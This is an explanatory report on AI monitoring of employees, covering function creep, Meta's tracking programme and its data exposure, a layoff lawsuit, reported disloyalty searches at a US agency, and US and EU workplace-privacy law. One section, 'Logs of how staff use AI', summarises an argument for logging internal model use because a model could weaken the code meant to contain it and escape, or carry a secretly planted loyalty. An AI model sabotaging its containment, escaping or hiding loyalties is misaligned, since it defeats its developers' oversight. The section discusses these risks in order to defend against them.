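Vendors already sell tools that do part of this job. Dunham (2026), in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, reports that Smarsh and Global Relay market software that looks for misconduct in workplace messages, which can include a manager's. In a Harris Poll survey of more than 1,300 US workers in April 2026, six in ten said they currently had a toxic boss. People use "toxic" for anything from rudeness to threats, so the figure doesn't measure harassment, but it helps explain why employers might be interested in such software.

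Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told Dunham that such software has two advantages over human observers. It can track a manager's behaviour across several years and many subordinates, and it can monitor private exchanges. A manager who is pleasant to most of the team may send one person abusive messages that nobody else would otherwise learn about. But the software misses whatever happens face to face, and may wrongly flag a joke between friends or a legitimate reprimand as bullying. To therefore recommends using it to decide which cases people should look at first, and asking vendors for independently verified error rates.

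For this to restrain the powerful, the firm would have to cover executives and disclose any exemptions. Flags about executives would have to go to someone they can't dismiss or overrule, such as independent board members or an outside regulator. No single executive should be able to change the policy, delete the records or switch off the monitor. Executives would also have to hold their business conversations on channels the monitor covers, which many bankers did not do even when the law required records.

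Existing software could help with some of this. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* describes a feature that estimates how many violations a policy misses among people it doesn't cover. If the estimate included exempt executives, the board could learn of possible violations without reading their messages. Purview also replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, so a reviewer might judge a message before learning that the chief executive wrote it, but the contents would often reveal the author.

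Employers have legitimate reasons to exempt some executive messages from monitoring. These messages include legal advice, merger plans and other people's medical or disciplinary problems, and a store of them would be especially valuable to an intruder. These reasons support narrow exemptions for particular conversations, but they are much weaker grounds for exempting a person from every check, since personnel staff and company lawyers handle equally sensitive material.

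No organisation has publicly shown that it meets all of these conditions. Banks probably come closest, because an outside regulator can punish them when senior staff evade record-keeping, but a duty to keep an executive's messages doesn't ensure that anyone independent examines them. Zapier's chief executive publishes the share of his messages that are public, and his leadership team's shares. But he chose the measure himself, and it doesn't show what the private messages contain.

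Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations at Fordham University, told Dunham that employees who already trust their leaders may believe that monitoring is for their benefit, while those who don't will see it as "Big Brother". He advised leaders to explain the system face to face and, ideally, to involve employees in designing it. An employer could give sceptical staff better evidence by publishing who is exempt, how many flags involved senior managers, and who decided what to do about those flags.

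## How monitoring built for one purpose is turned to another

An employer's published rules on who is exempt from its monitor and what happens to the flags describe how the monitor works today. A later executive could use the same software, and all the messages it has stored, for a different purpose.

Critics call this function creep, usually meaning the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes. Hundreds of publications a year used the term before anyone wrote a paper about the concept itself, according to *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021). Koops defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", meaning what the system ought to be doing. The change is imperceptible because it looks like a small extension of existing work, and transformative because it produces a different kind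 of system. It is contestable because people who notice it can reasonably disagree about whether the new activity is proper.

### From fraud check to redundancy list

Suppose the example firm plans to cut 500 jobs, and a director wonders which staff are likely to leave anyway. The firm already stores messages that might show this, because the fraud check needed them. An administrator adds a sentence to the monitor's instructions telling it to look for these staff. The administrator has permission to edit policies, and the director thinks of the result as one more report, so neither consults the firm's lawyers. Nobody tells the staff, because the handbook has always mentioned monitoring "for security and other business purposes".

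The employer now uses a fraud detector to help decide who loses a job. The change took five steps, none of them dramatic, and an employer with older software could have taken them too, though with more difficulty.

| Step | With a keyword filter and an archive | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The firm already has the data | Messages | Messages, call transcripts, scores and flags |
| Somebody asks a new question | They must turn it into a list of words | They can write it as a sentence |
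| Somebody makes a technical change | New software, or a long word list that works badly | An edited instruction |
| Approval is weak | The cost may require a budget request | The administrator's existing permission may be enough |
| Staff receive no notice | People hired to read the messages may talk | Nothing visible changes |

The biggest difference is in the technical change required. The firm might currently instruct the model to flag any attempt to obtain money or confidential information by deception. The administrator could add "and any message suggesting that the writer wants another job". The expanded instruction would also work on the seven-year archive, including messages that people wrote long before anyone thought of looking for this.

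Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, which sells survey and feedback software, described the same ability as an advantage. He said in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that language models can now extract from chat and comments how people feel about an issue, how strongly, and what they intend to do. He distinguished "listening", which employers disclose and whose results they report only for groups, from monitoring, which is often secret and punitive. In his example, a company tells staff that it will look for common themes in the chat of a quarterly webinar. That seems harmless only as long as the company keeps its word. If the stored chat still has names attached, a manager could ask a month later who wrote the angriest comments.

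Some monitors are much harder to redirect. A deepfake detector is built to detect signs of synthesis, so it can't be instructed to find discontent. The data behind an identity checker is easier to reuse. A firm could compare its staff's enrolled voice samples with an anonymous message on its ethics line to identify the caller.

Function creep is much older than language models. *Digital identity architectures* (2023) describes how Pakistan's authorities linked the national identity system to criminal databases to help investigators. Kornweitz points out in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that a system that controls entry to a workplace can also track attendance or check whether workers are wearing masks. Those changes needed new links between databases or new software, and a language model removes much of that work.

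A monitor can also become more harmful without changing its purpose. Naarttijärvi (2022), in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, describes how officials weakened the strict limits first placed on surveillance powers, arguing that the limits made the powers less effective. The example firm would also be tempted to weaken a safeguard, human review, because checking false flags costs about a hundred times as much as running its cheapest model. Without that review, the monitor would still be looking for fraud, but staff would have lost their main protection against its mistakes.

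### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta told its US staff in April 2026 that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. The software, part of a programme called the Model Capability Initiative, would run on a designated list of work apps and websites (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta wanted the recordings to train AI agents, which still struggled with basic computer tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu.

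The programme didn't flag or block anything, so it was not an AI monitor in the full sense. But it recorded much of what a content monitor scans, because staff type their messages and read them on a screen. Gmail was on the approved list. When employees worried about personal information, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

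Meta said that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data for any other purpose, including performance reviews. Bosworth said the project had completed a privacy review, but that employees could not opt out on a company laptop. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, which gave staff reason to wonder what else the company might do with a detailed record of their work.

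#### What the software collected

The programme soon turned out to collect more than Meta had first described. One employee published an internal analysis of how the software worked, and colleagues replicated it. She concluded that Meta had attached the programme to its existing data-security software, according to a Reuters account in NewsX's *Meta collecting employee computer usage data to train AI*. By her account, this gave the programme access to code changes, the web addresses people visited and whatever they copied and pasted, which it stored unencrypted. Meta disputed the analysis. Two other employees told Reuters that the post later disappeared.

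If she was right, this is the closest known parallel to the redundancy list at the example firm. Security software needs very broad access to a computer to catch leaks, and that access would have been just as useful for collecting training data. Meta told staff about the new purpose, so the change was less hidden than the kind Koops defined, but staff could not refuse it.

Meta had also said that the programme covered US employees. It later acknowledged that the tool could capture emails and chats that staff elsewhere sent to American colleagues, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) summarises Reuters reporting that internal documents showed the tool was recording more about European staff than Meta had publicly acknowledged.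 A limit based on who owns the computer doesn't work well for communication, because every message also involves another person.

#### Protest and exposure

By the end of May, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the programme. They warned of security risks, including the "potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure", according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told a company meeting that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire instead.

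In early June, Meta made some concessions. It strengthened privacy protections, let some staff request exemptions and gave employees a button to pause the tracking for 30 minutes, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). The petitioners kept asking for the whole programme to end, and their petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures.

The breach they had warned about came to light within weeks. On 18 June somebody at Meta discovered that employees across the company could open the programme's databases, and an initial patch failed to secure them, a Meta vice-president confirmed (Outlook Business, *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*, 2026). According to an internal security notice of 22 June, the exposure involved employee data across 45,000 tables in Hive, a system for storing large datasets. The tables included "full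 prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data", according to documents that WIRED saw. One employee said that personal tax and medical records were also exposed (Quartz, 2026). Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5.

Meta paused the programme the same day. The cause was a permissions fault, not an outside attack, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said there was "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth admitted to staff that the implementation had not met the standards in its privacy review.

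The exposure shows that a promise to use data for only one purpose can offer little protection when access permissions fail. While the tables were open, a manager who was curious about a subordinate could have looked at the data without anyone's approval. This was not function creep in itself, since Meta did not decide to use the data for something new. The presence of performance data in the tables is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that Meta used its training data to assess anyone.

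The programme was still suspended in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not cancelled it permanently and had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company had not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

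Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company on 13 July over how it chose people to lay off. All had taken protected medical or family leave and had requested or received a disability accommodation, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026). They allege that Meta used AI systems to score and rank staff, and that people on leave did badly because they could not build up a productivity score while away from work.

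*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the "constellation" of tools that the plaintiffs describe. It includes productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages and email; dashboards of how much each employee used AI; AI-assisted performance reviews; and "second brain" agents that Meta had trained on employees' own communications and documents. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

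Meta denies the plaintiffs' claims. Linh Doan, one of its human resources directors, stated in a declaration to the court that human business leaders made every selection, using neutral criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and specialised skills. Doan also stated that AI made none of the decisions and that no plaintiff was selected because of leave or disability.

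Both accounts could be partly true. A manager might choose people by their performance ratings without consulting any AI system, even though software had influenced those ratings earlier. The manager could then honestly say that a person made the decision. To settle this, an investigator would have to find out where each rating came from as well as who signed the list.

It is also uncertain whether the Model Capability Initiative is connected to the case. The data that the plaintiffs describe overlap heavily with what the programme recorded, but a company of Meta's size has other ways to log activity, and its security software may already have collected some of the same data. The timing slightly favours Meta, which planned to start the layoffs in May. If it chose people before then, the programme would have provided only a few weeks of company-wide data. If Meta used that data for layoffs,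 it broke its promise not to use it for any other purpose.

In July, Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs while the claims went to arbitration. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits" but had not shown that they were likely to win, because the two sides' declarations conflicted and nobody had yet tested Meta's account. He reasoned that an arbitrator could later compensate people for lost jobs, health coverage and shares. Four plaintiffs held visas sponsored by Meta and might have to leave the country within 60 days, so he asked for more information about them before deciding whether they needed emergency protection. In October, *Human Resources Director* still described the claims as allegations.

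### The search for disloyalty reported at a US agency

In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described a more political use of monitoring. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was Elon Musk's team for cutting staff and spending across the US government. Two unnamed people said Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency had told managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor workers' communications, including on Microsoft Teams. The appointees said DOGE was looking for language hostile to Trump or Musk, and for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission. A third unnamed source familiar with the agency gave a similar account.

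Reuters could not independently confirm that anyone had put the AI into use. Two of its sources described what appointees had told managers, which is good evidence that managers were warned but much weaker evidence that the software worked. The appointees might have been mistaken or might have exaggerated to frighten people. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to requests for comment.

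After publication, the EPA said it was looking at AI to "better optimize agency functions and administrative efficiencies", but denied using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". The agency did not directly address whether it was using AI to monitor what staff wrote. An agency could truthfully issue the same denial while scanning Teams for criticism of the president.

The warning could have changed people's behaviour even if the software never ran. One manager reportedly told staff to "be careful what you say, what you type and what you do". Staff had good reason to take this seriously, because the agency had put nearly 600 employees on leave since January. Kornweitz describes a similar effect in Syria, where Red Crescent workers helped enter aid recipients' biometric data into a United Nations food-aid database. When the UN agency announced a partnership with Palantir,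 an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies, the workers feared that the Syrian government would see them as informants. They feared retribution even though, according to the UN agency, Palantir did not have access to the personal data.

A search for hostility would also be very inaccurate about individuals. Suppose each employee writes 840 messages a month, as at the example firm, and the monitor wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless messages as hostile. If these errors fall at random, the chance that a perfectly loyal employee gets at least one flag in a month is

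1 − 0.995^840 ≈ 98.5%

At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would still be about 57%. An official who wanted to dismiss a particular person could therefore nearly always find a flag to justify doing so. A monitor bought by an agency to detect fraud might be even less accurate, because nobody would have tested it on political opinions.

DOGE's own communications were less open to inspection. One person told Reuters that the team used Signal, which can delete messages after a set time. In March, a federal judge ordered DOGE to start handing records to an ethics watchdog, which said in April that it had received none. If officials use disappearing messages to approve a new purpose for a monitor, investigators may later be unable to establish who approved it and why.

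### Logs of how staff use AI

AI developers have a strong safety reason to monitor their staff's use of internal AI models, which would create another large record of what staff write. Developers use unreleased models for important internal work, including writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this use is largely unmonitored. A model that helped write the code meant to contain it could weaken that code and escape. The post compares an AI developer to a laboratory that tests new pathogens, where an accident inside the building can harm people outside it.

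The post recommends that developers at least log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming, and follow up on anything worrying. It also argues that developers will probably soon need systems that can step in while a model is working.

These logs would be most valuable when the significance of a model's action becomes clear only later. If an engineer finds a hidden weakness in a security program in June, the team will want to know which model wrote that code in March and what else it wrote that week. Logs could also reveal a person misusing a model, such as an executive who told one to build a secret loyalty into its successor. The case for keeping them is considerably stronger than the case for storing years of office chat, because models can act much faster than people can check their work.

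A log of what an AI agent does also records what people say to it. An employee might ask an agent to help draft a complaint about a manager or to explain the rules on medical leave. The agent also reads other people's messages and files to do its work. If each of the example firm's 10,000 staff gave an agent five tasks a day, and the agent read 20 messages or documents for each task, a log of everything the agents read would grow by a million items a day, more than twice the number of messages the staff send. Many would be duplicates, but many would come from people who had never used the agent.

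A firm could not remove employees' messages from the log without weakening the safety check. If an agent deleted a folder, a reviewer would need to read its instructions to know whether it had obeyed an employee or acted on its own. Those instructions would also be some of the most sensitive text in the log if someone used it for another purpose.

**Discipline.** A manager who suspected an employee of idleness could use the log to see when, how often and for what the employee used an agent. The log could also show that somebody spent an hour on a job application or asked an agent the same basic question several times. The closest public example is the allegation, which Meta denies, that the company considered data from its dashboards of AI use when choosing whom to lay off.

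Investigators looking for the source of a leak could search for everyone who had asked an agent about a document before it appeared in the press. This would go further than the kind of search OpenAI has reportedly run on its staff's messages and files, because the agent's log also shows what people were curious about. But an engineer who asked about a dangerous test result out of concern, or as part of the job, would often leave the same record as a leaker.

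A court can order a company to hand over logs, as happened with ChatGPT conversations in the publishers' case against OpenAI. A government might also ask which employees had discussed a foreign customer or prepared to talk to a regulator. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns an identity system for AI agents in China, describes how a power to trace agents for serious crimes could spread to administrative infractions, civil disputes and routine surveillance. Requiring legal approval helps only while the law keeps the list of permitted reasons short. The paper treats this spread as a governance problem that technical design can't solve, and proposes institutions to make it easier to detect and reverse.

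There is little public evidence that developers reuse safety logs in these ways. Outside the workplace, though, companies have found new uses for what people tell AI systems. Fortune's *Meta to use users AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025) reported that Meta would use these conversations to tailor advertising. Meta's exposed tables also contained "full prompts", so at least one large developer has already made such records accessible to people who should not have been able to read them.

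### Whether the risk is speculative

An employer could fairly reply that most monitoring systems serve the purpose they were bought for, and that critics rely on a few alarming stories. Neither the Meta case nor the EPA story proves that anyone turned monitoring data against staff. Meta's programme is known to have collected more than the company first disclosed, and its access controls failed. The EPA story relies on unnamed sources, and the denial was incomplete.

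Some scholars of surveillance reject the idea that new uses follow automatically from a technology. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen discuss warnings against such determinism and research that attributes creep partly to users' creativity. On this view, a monitor that could search for disloyalty will do so only if somebody wants to use it that way and nobody stops them. Kornweitz, by contrast, argues that algorithmic systems are built for reuse and that function creep is how they normally operate.

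The two positions can be reconciled. Language models make new uses possible in almost every firm that has a monitor, but the people in charge still decide whether to try them. Kornweitz's argument is good evidence of what monitors can do, but gives little indication of how often employers repurpose them. Kornweitz also sees value in some reuse. Researchers once repurposed a system that scored patients' health risks and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. An employee might likewise prove harassment using messages that the firm kept for fraud checks. A new purpose can therefore be an improvement, so each one should be judged on its merits.

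The number of known cases is a poor measure of how common function creep is. Meta's staff learned of the exposure because an employee reported it, and the EPA story became public because people talked to journalists. If a firm quietly edited a prompt, or its administrator refused to edit one, the news would probably not cover it, and nobody has a reliable count of either kind of case.

Auditing the systems' histories would give better evidence. An auditor could choose employers at random, compare each monitor's original purpose with every later change to its instructions, and read the log of who searched for what. Dismissal files would show whether managers had cited data the firm collected for security. The reply would be much stronger if such audits found few new uses, or found that staff had often proposed new uses and been turned down. The sample would need to be fairly large. If auditors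 examined 100 employers and found no function creep, the true share of employers with it could still be as high as about 3% (with 95% confidence).

Even a low rate of repurposing can matter when data is kept for years. Suppose a monitor has a 2% chance of being put to a new use each year. The example firm keeps its messages for seven years, so the chance of at least one new use in that time is 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13%. An employee could reasonably worry about what a future manager will do with an old message, even if the employer is right that most monitors are used only for their original purpose.

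Meta's dispute with its former staff could provide some of the missing evidence. If the company kept records of which programs read which tables, those records would show whether the tools that scored employees used data from the Model Capability Initiative. But the claims are going to arbitration, which is usually private, so the answer may never become public.

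## What the law allows and forbids

If Meta had used its recordings to choose whom to lay off, the legality would have depended heavily on where each employee worked. American law mostly requires employers to disclose their monitoring or get somebody's consent, and sets few limits on how they use the results. European law also requires employers to have a good enough reason for the monitoring, and makes it hard for them to use the data for any other purpose.

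### May the employer listen?

The main federal statute in the United States is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Its wiretap rules ban intercepting calls or messages in transit, and its stored-communications rules ban unauthorised access to messages stored by a service. Adem, Mitchell and Pontious point out in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* that broad exceptions let employers monitor their own systems and intercept communications in the ordinary course of business. One participant's consent is usually enough too, so if an employee agrees to a monitor on a call, federal law doesn't require the other speaker to agree.

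The exceptions have limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that an employer monitoring sales calls could listen to a personal call only long enough to determine that it was personal. A supervisor can hang up at that point, but a deepfake detector has to keep monitoring the call in case the speaker changes. Employers also may not break into personal accounts. Gelman and colleagues describe a New York case in which a fitness company did so, and the court barred it from using the emails as evidence.

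About a dozen states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording. In 2006 California's supreme court applied that rule to a broker's office in Georgia that had recorded calls with clients in California. A firm with clients across the country therefore can't safely rely on one person's consent.

Public employers must also respect the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches by the government. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a city's search of a police officer's texts on a work pager because the search had a work-related purpose and was limited in scope. A federal agency that searched every Teams message for hostility to the president would have much more trouble meeting that test.

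The National Labor Relations Act separately protects talk about pay and unions. It gives most private-sector employees the right to organise, and employers may not spy on them while they do it. If the example firm's administrator added "complaints about pay" to the monitor's instructions, the firm would probably break this law. In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the board that enforces the Act, tried to extend this protection. She urged the board to presume a violation whenever an employer's surveillance and management practices, taken together, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from organising. The employer would then have had to justify those practices.

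Her acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The board had never adopted her proposal, so the Act didn't change. But only the general counsel can issue a complaint, so employees can't take a case to the board on their own, and the counsel's priorities strongly affect which cases reach it.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, including reading an employee's messages. Most employers rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that the monitoring is necessary for a real purpose and that employees' interests don't outweigh it. The regulation names fraud prevention and network security as possible legitimate interests, so a payment-fraud monitor has a fair chance of qualifying. Necessity is harder to show, because a regulator can ask why a rule that staff confirm payment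 requests by calling back wouldn't have been enough.

#### *Bărbulescu v. Romania*

The leading European judgment on employers reading staff messages came from the European Court of Human Rights in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When he said he had used the account only for work, it produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée, some about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

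By 11 votes to 6, the court's Grand Chamber held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. They had not established whether the company warned him in advance that it might read the content of his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employer's instructions, the judges wrote, "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". (He won only his legal costs.)

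The judgment binds governments, but national courts apply its factors to disputes with private employers.

| Factor | What it could mean for the example firm's content monitor |
|---|---|
| Advance warning | Staff must know before it starts, and know that it reads content |
| Extent of the monitoring | Reading everyone's messages indefinitely counts heavily against the firm |
| Reasons | Content needs a stronger justification than metadata |
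| Less intrusive methods | The firm may have to explain why checking only payment requests isn't enough |
| Consequences for the employee | A prompt to ring the director is easier to justify than a dismissal |
| Safeguards | The firm needs limits on access to content, and staff need a court that can review what it did |

### Must the employer tell staff?

No general federal law requires private employers in the United States to announce monitoring. Maine recently joined Connecticut, Delaware and New York in requiring notice, according to Littler's *Maine joins three northeastern states regulating workplace electronic monitoring*. New York employers must give new staff written notice, get their acknowledgment and post the policy at work, according to Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance*. The state attorney general can seek penalties of $500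 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 for a third. New York exempts software that manages the type or volume of email, doesn't target individuals, and serves only to maintain or protect the system. This exemption clearly covers a spam filter, but probably not a monitor that sends an employee's name to compliance.

Maine's act became law without the governor's signature on 11 January 2026, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). Fisher Phillips expected it to take effect in July. Employers must tell applicants about surveillance during interviews, tell employees before it starts, and repeat the notice in writing every year. Employees can also refuse to install monitoring apps on their own phones, which would make it harder for a firm to monitor conversations outside its official channels.

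The Maine Department of Labor's *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026), a workplace poster, lists a maximum fine of $500 per violation and warns employers not to punish anyone who asserts these rights. Gelman and colleagues include Maine among the states where employees can sue, but a Fisher Phillips article republished by JD Supra says employees there can't. The poster mentions only a fine, which fits the Fisher Phillips reading better.

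An employer in Maine could apparently comply by telling staff that it "engages in employer surveillance", without describing what its software looks for. Under the GDPR, an employer must tell people its purposes and legal basis for processing their data, who receives the data and how long it keeps the data. It must also tell them before it uses the data for a new purpose.

The UK has kept similar rules since leaving the EU. In guidance on monitoring workers published in October 2023, its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told employers to explain the nature, extent and reasons for monitoring, to choose the least intrusive method that works, and to assess the risks before starting any monitoring likely to be high-risk. Secret monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional cases, such as when warning workers would make it impossible to investigate a suspected crime.

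### May the employer reuse the data?

The redundancy list described earlier would almost certainly break the GDPR. An employer that collects messages to detect fraud can use them only for compatible purposes, and predicting who wants to leave isn't one. In most American states the same list could well be legal, as long as the firm had disclosed its monitoring and didn't discriminate or single out union supporters.

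California is a partial exception. Its consumer privacy law has covered employees since 2023 and requires larger businesses to use personal data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate. The law also includes a right to make a business limit its use of sensitive information to specified necessary purposes, according to a California Assembly analysis.

European regulators have fined several employers over data about their staff:

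- Germany's H&M case led to a fine of €35.3 million in 2020. Managers in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' health, holidays and family problems. A configuration error then opened the files to the whole company, much as a permissions fault later opened Meta's tables.
- France's regulator fined Amazon's warehouse business €32 million in 2023. Gelman and colleagues describe the handheld scanners there as work tools that Amazon repurposed for surveillance. One measure flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one.
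- A French property company paid a much smaller price in December 2024, a fine of €40,000, for continuous video with sound and software that took screenshots and measured "inactivity".
- In 2025 Italy's regulator fined the Lombardy region €50,000, partly for keeping the metadata of staff emails for 90 days without the safeguards Italian labour law requires.

None of these four cases involved an AI system reading messages for fraud, so they don't show how a regulator would treat such a system. The Italian fine is the most relevant because the region was fined over email records even though no one read the content.

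The US state of Illinois gives voiceprints stronger protection. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must explain in writing why it wants a person's voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and get a written release before taking it. The company can't sell the voiceprint, and must destroy it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the company's last contact with the person, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one.

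The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every fingerprint scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. If the example firm enrolled 1,000 Illinois employees without a release, it could now owe $1 million to $5 million.

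### May the employer infer emotion?

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

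The exception is narrow. Software that detects burnout or depression remains illegal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). The European Commission's guidance limits "safety" to protecting life and health, and specifically excludes protecting property against fraud. An employer therefore can't cite the Arup case to justify software that detects nervousness in an employee's voice.

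However, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists inferring emotions from written text among the uses that remain allowed, along with tracking the emotions of a call centre's customers. A firm could therefore score the mood of every Slack message without breaking this ban, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

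California closed that gap with a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bans AI surveillance tools that recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". Its definition of such tools includes those that collect communications, so it seems to cover chat as well as voice. It is less clear whether the ban covers a product that reports only a department's average mood, though such a product may have to score each person's messages first.

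The California law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* (2026). It allows penalties of up to $500 per violation, which the firm notes could add up quickly if officials count each employee or each use separately. The law permits tools that "ensure safety" but doesn't define safety, so employers may try to interpret the word more broadly than they could in Europe. It also exempts monitoring that defence and aviation contractors reasonably need to comply with federal rules or contracts.

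### Which monitors are high-risk in Europe?

The AI Act permits most other software that monitors workers but classes it as "high-risk". The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell staff and their representatives about it before using it.

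An amending law postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The amendment also clarifies the grace period for systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A monitor sold before the deadline may therefore escape the duties unless its design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether adding a sentence to its prompt would count as a significant change.

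The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would classify systems based on their purpose. A system for systematically monitoring behaviour would be high-risk even if it doesn't affect anyone's pay, and "behaviour" can include how people interact with colleagues or engage with trade unions. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't change the classification.

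The draft exempts systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets, and systems used only to meet a legal duty. It also exempts tools that help workers avoid mistakes, such as sending information to the wrong person, as long as only the worker sees the warning. A deepfake alert shown only to the worker would probably qualify. A fraud monitor would lose its exemption if the firm began using its flags to assess staff, so employers would have a reason to keep its purpose narrow.

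### Who can object?

German employees can object collectively through a works council, where one exists. The council has a say over any technical system that monitors behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this to systems that could do so even if the employer doesn't intend it. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides, so the council can delay a monitor and shape its rules but may not be able to block it permanently. An employer that goes ahead alone risks a court order to switch the system off. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2024 that agreements with a works council must still comply with the GDPR, so the council can't sign away employees' rights.

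Under the GDPR, people in the EU can ask for a copy of their data, object to monitoring that rests on legitimate interests, complain to a regulator or sue. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR also restricts the use of software alone to make decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal.

California's Senate Bill 947 will similarly bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. The state's chamber of commerce opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session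 with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. At the example firm, where only one flag in 500 is correct, such corroboration would protect many people, provided the reviewer looked beyond the monitor's own explanation.

Elsewhere in the United States, what an employee can do depends on which law the employer broke. Someone whose call an employer illegally intercepted can sue under federal law for $10,000 or more. Someone in New York who never received the required notice must rely on the attorney general to act. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center as saying there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring. That is an exaggeration, given the notice and wiretap laws, but those laws contain few rules on what an employer may do once it has announced a monitor.

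### One call between New York, Munich and Chicago

Suppose the example firm's finance director works in Munich and joins a video call with a clerk in New York and a client in Chicago. The firm wants an AI agent to compare the director's voice with a stored sample and to check all three voices for signs of synthesis. The agent hears everything that anyone says, so the rules of all three places may apply. The firm should take these steps before it lets the agent listen:

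1. Limit the agent's job to the two checks, with no transcript and no emotion scores. An agent that judged the director's nervousness would break the AI Act's ban.
2. Carry out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data, and record why a call back to the director wouldn't be enough.
3. Reach an agreement with the Munich works council, if there is one. This may take months, so it should start early.
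4. Find a legal ground for the director's voice sample. The GDPR generally bans using biometric data to identify someone, and a legitimate interest doesn't lift that ban. The firm needs the director's explicit consent, or a basis in employment law or a collective agreement.
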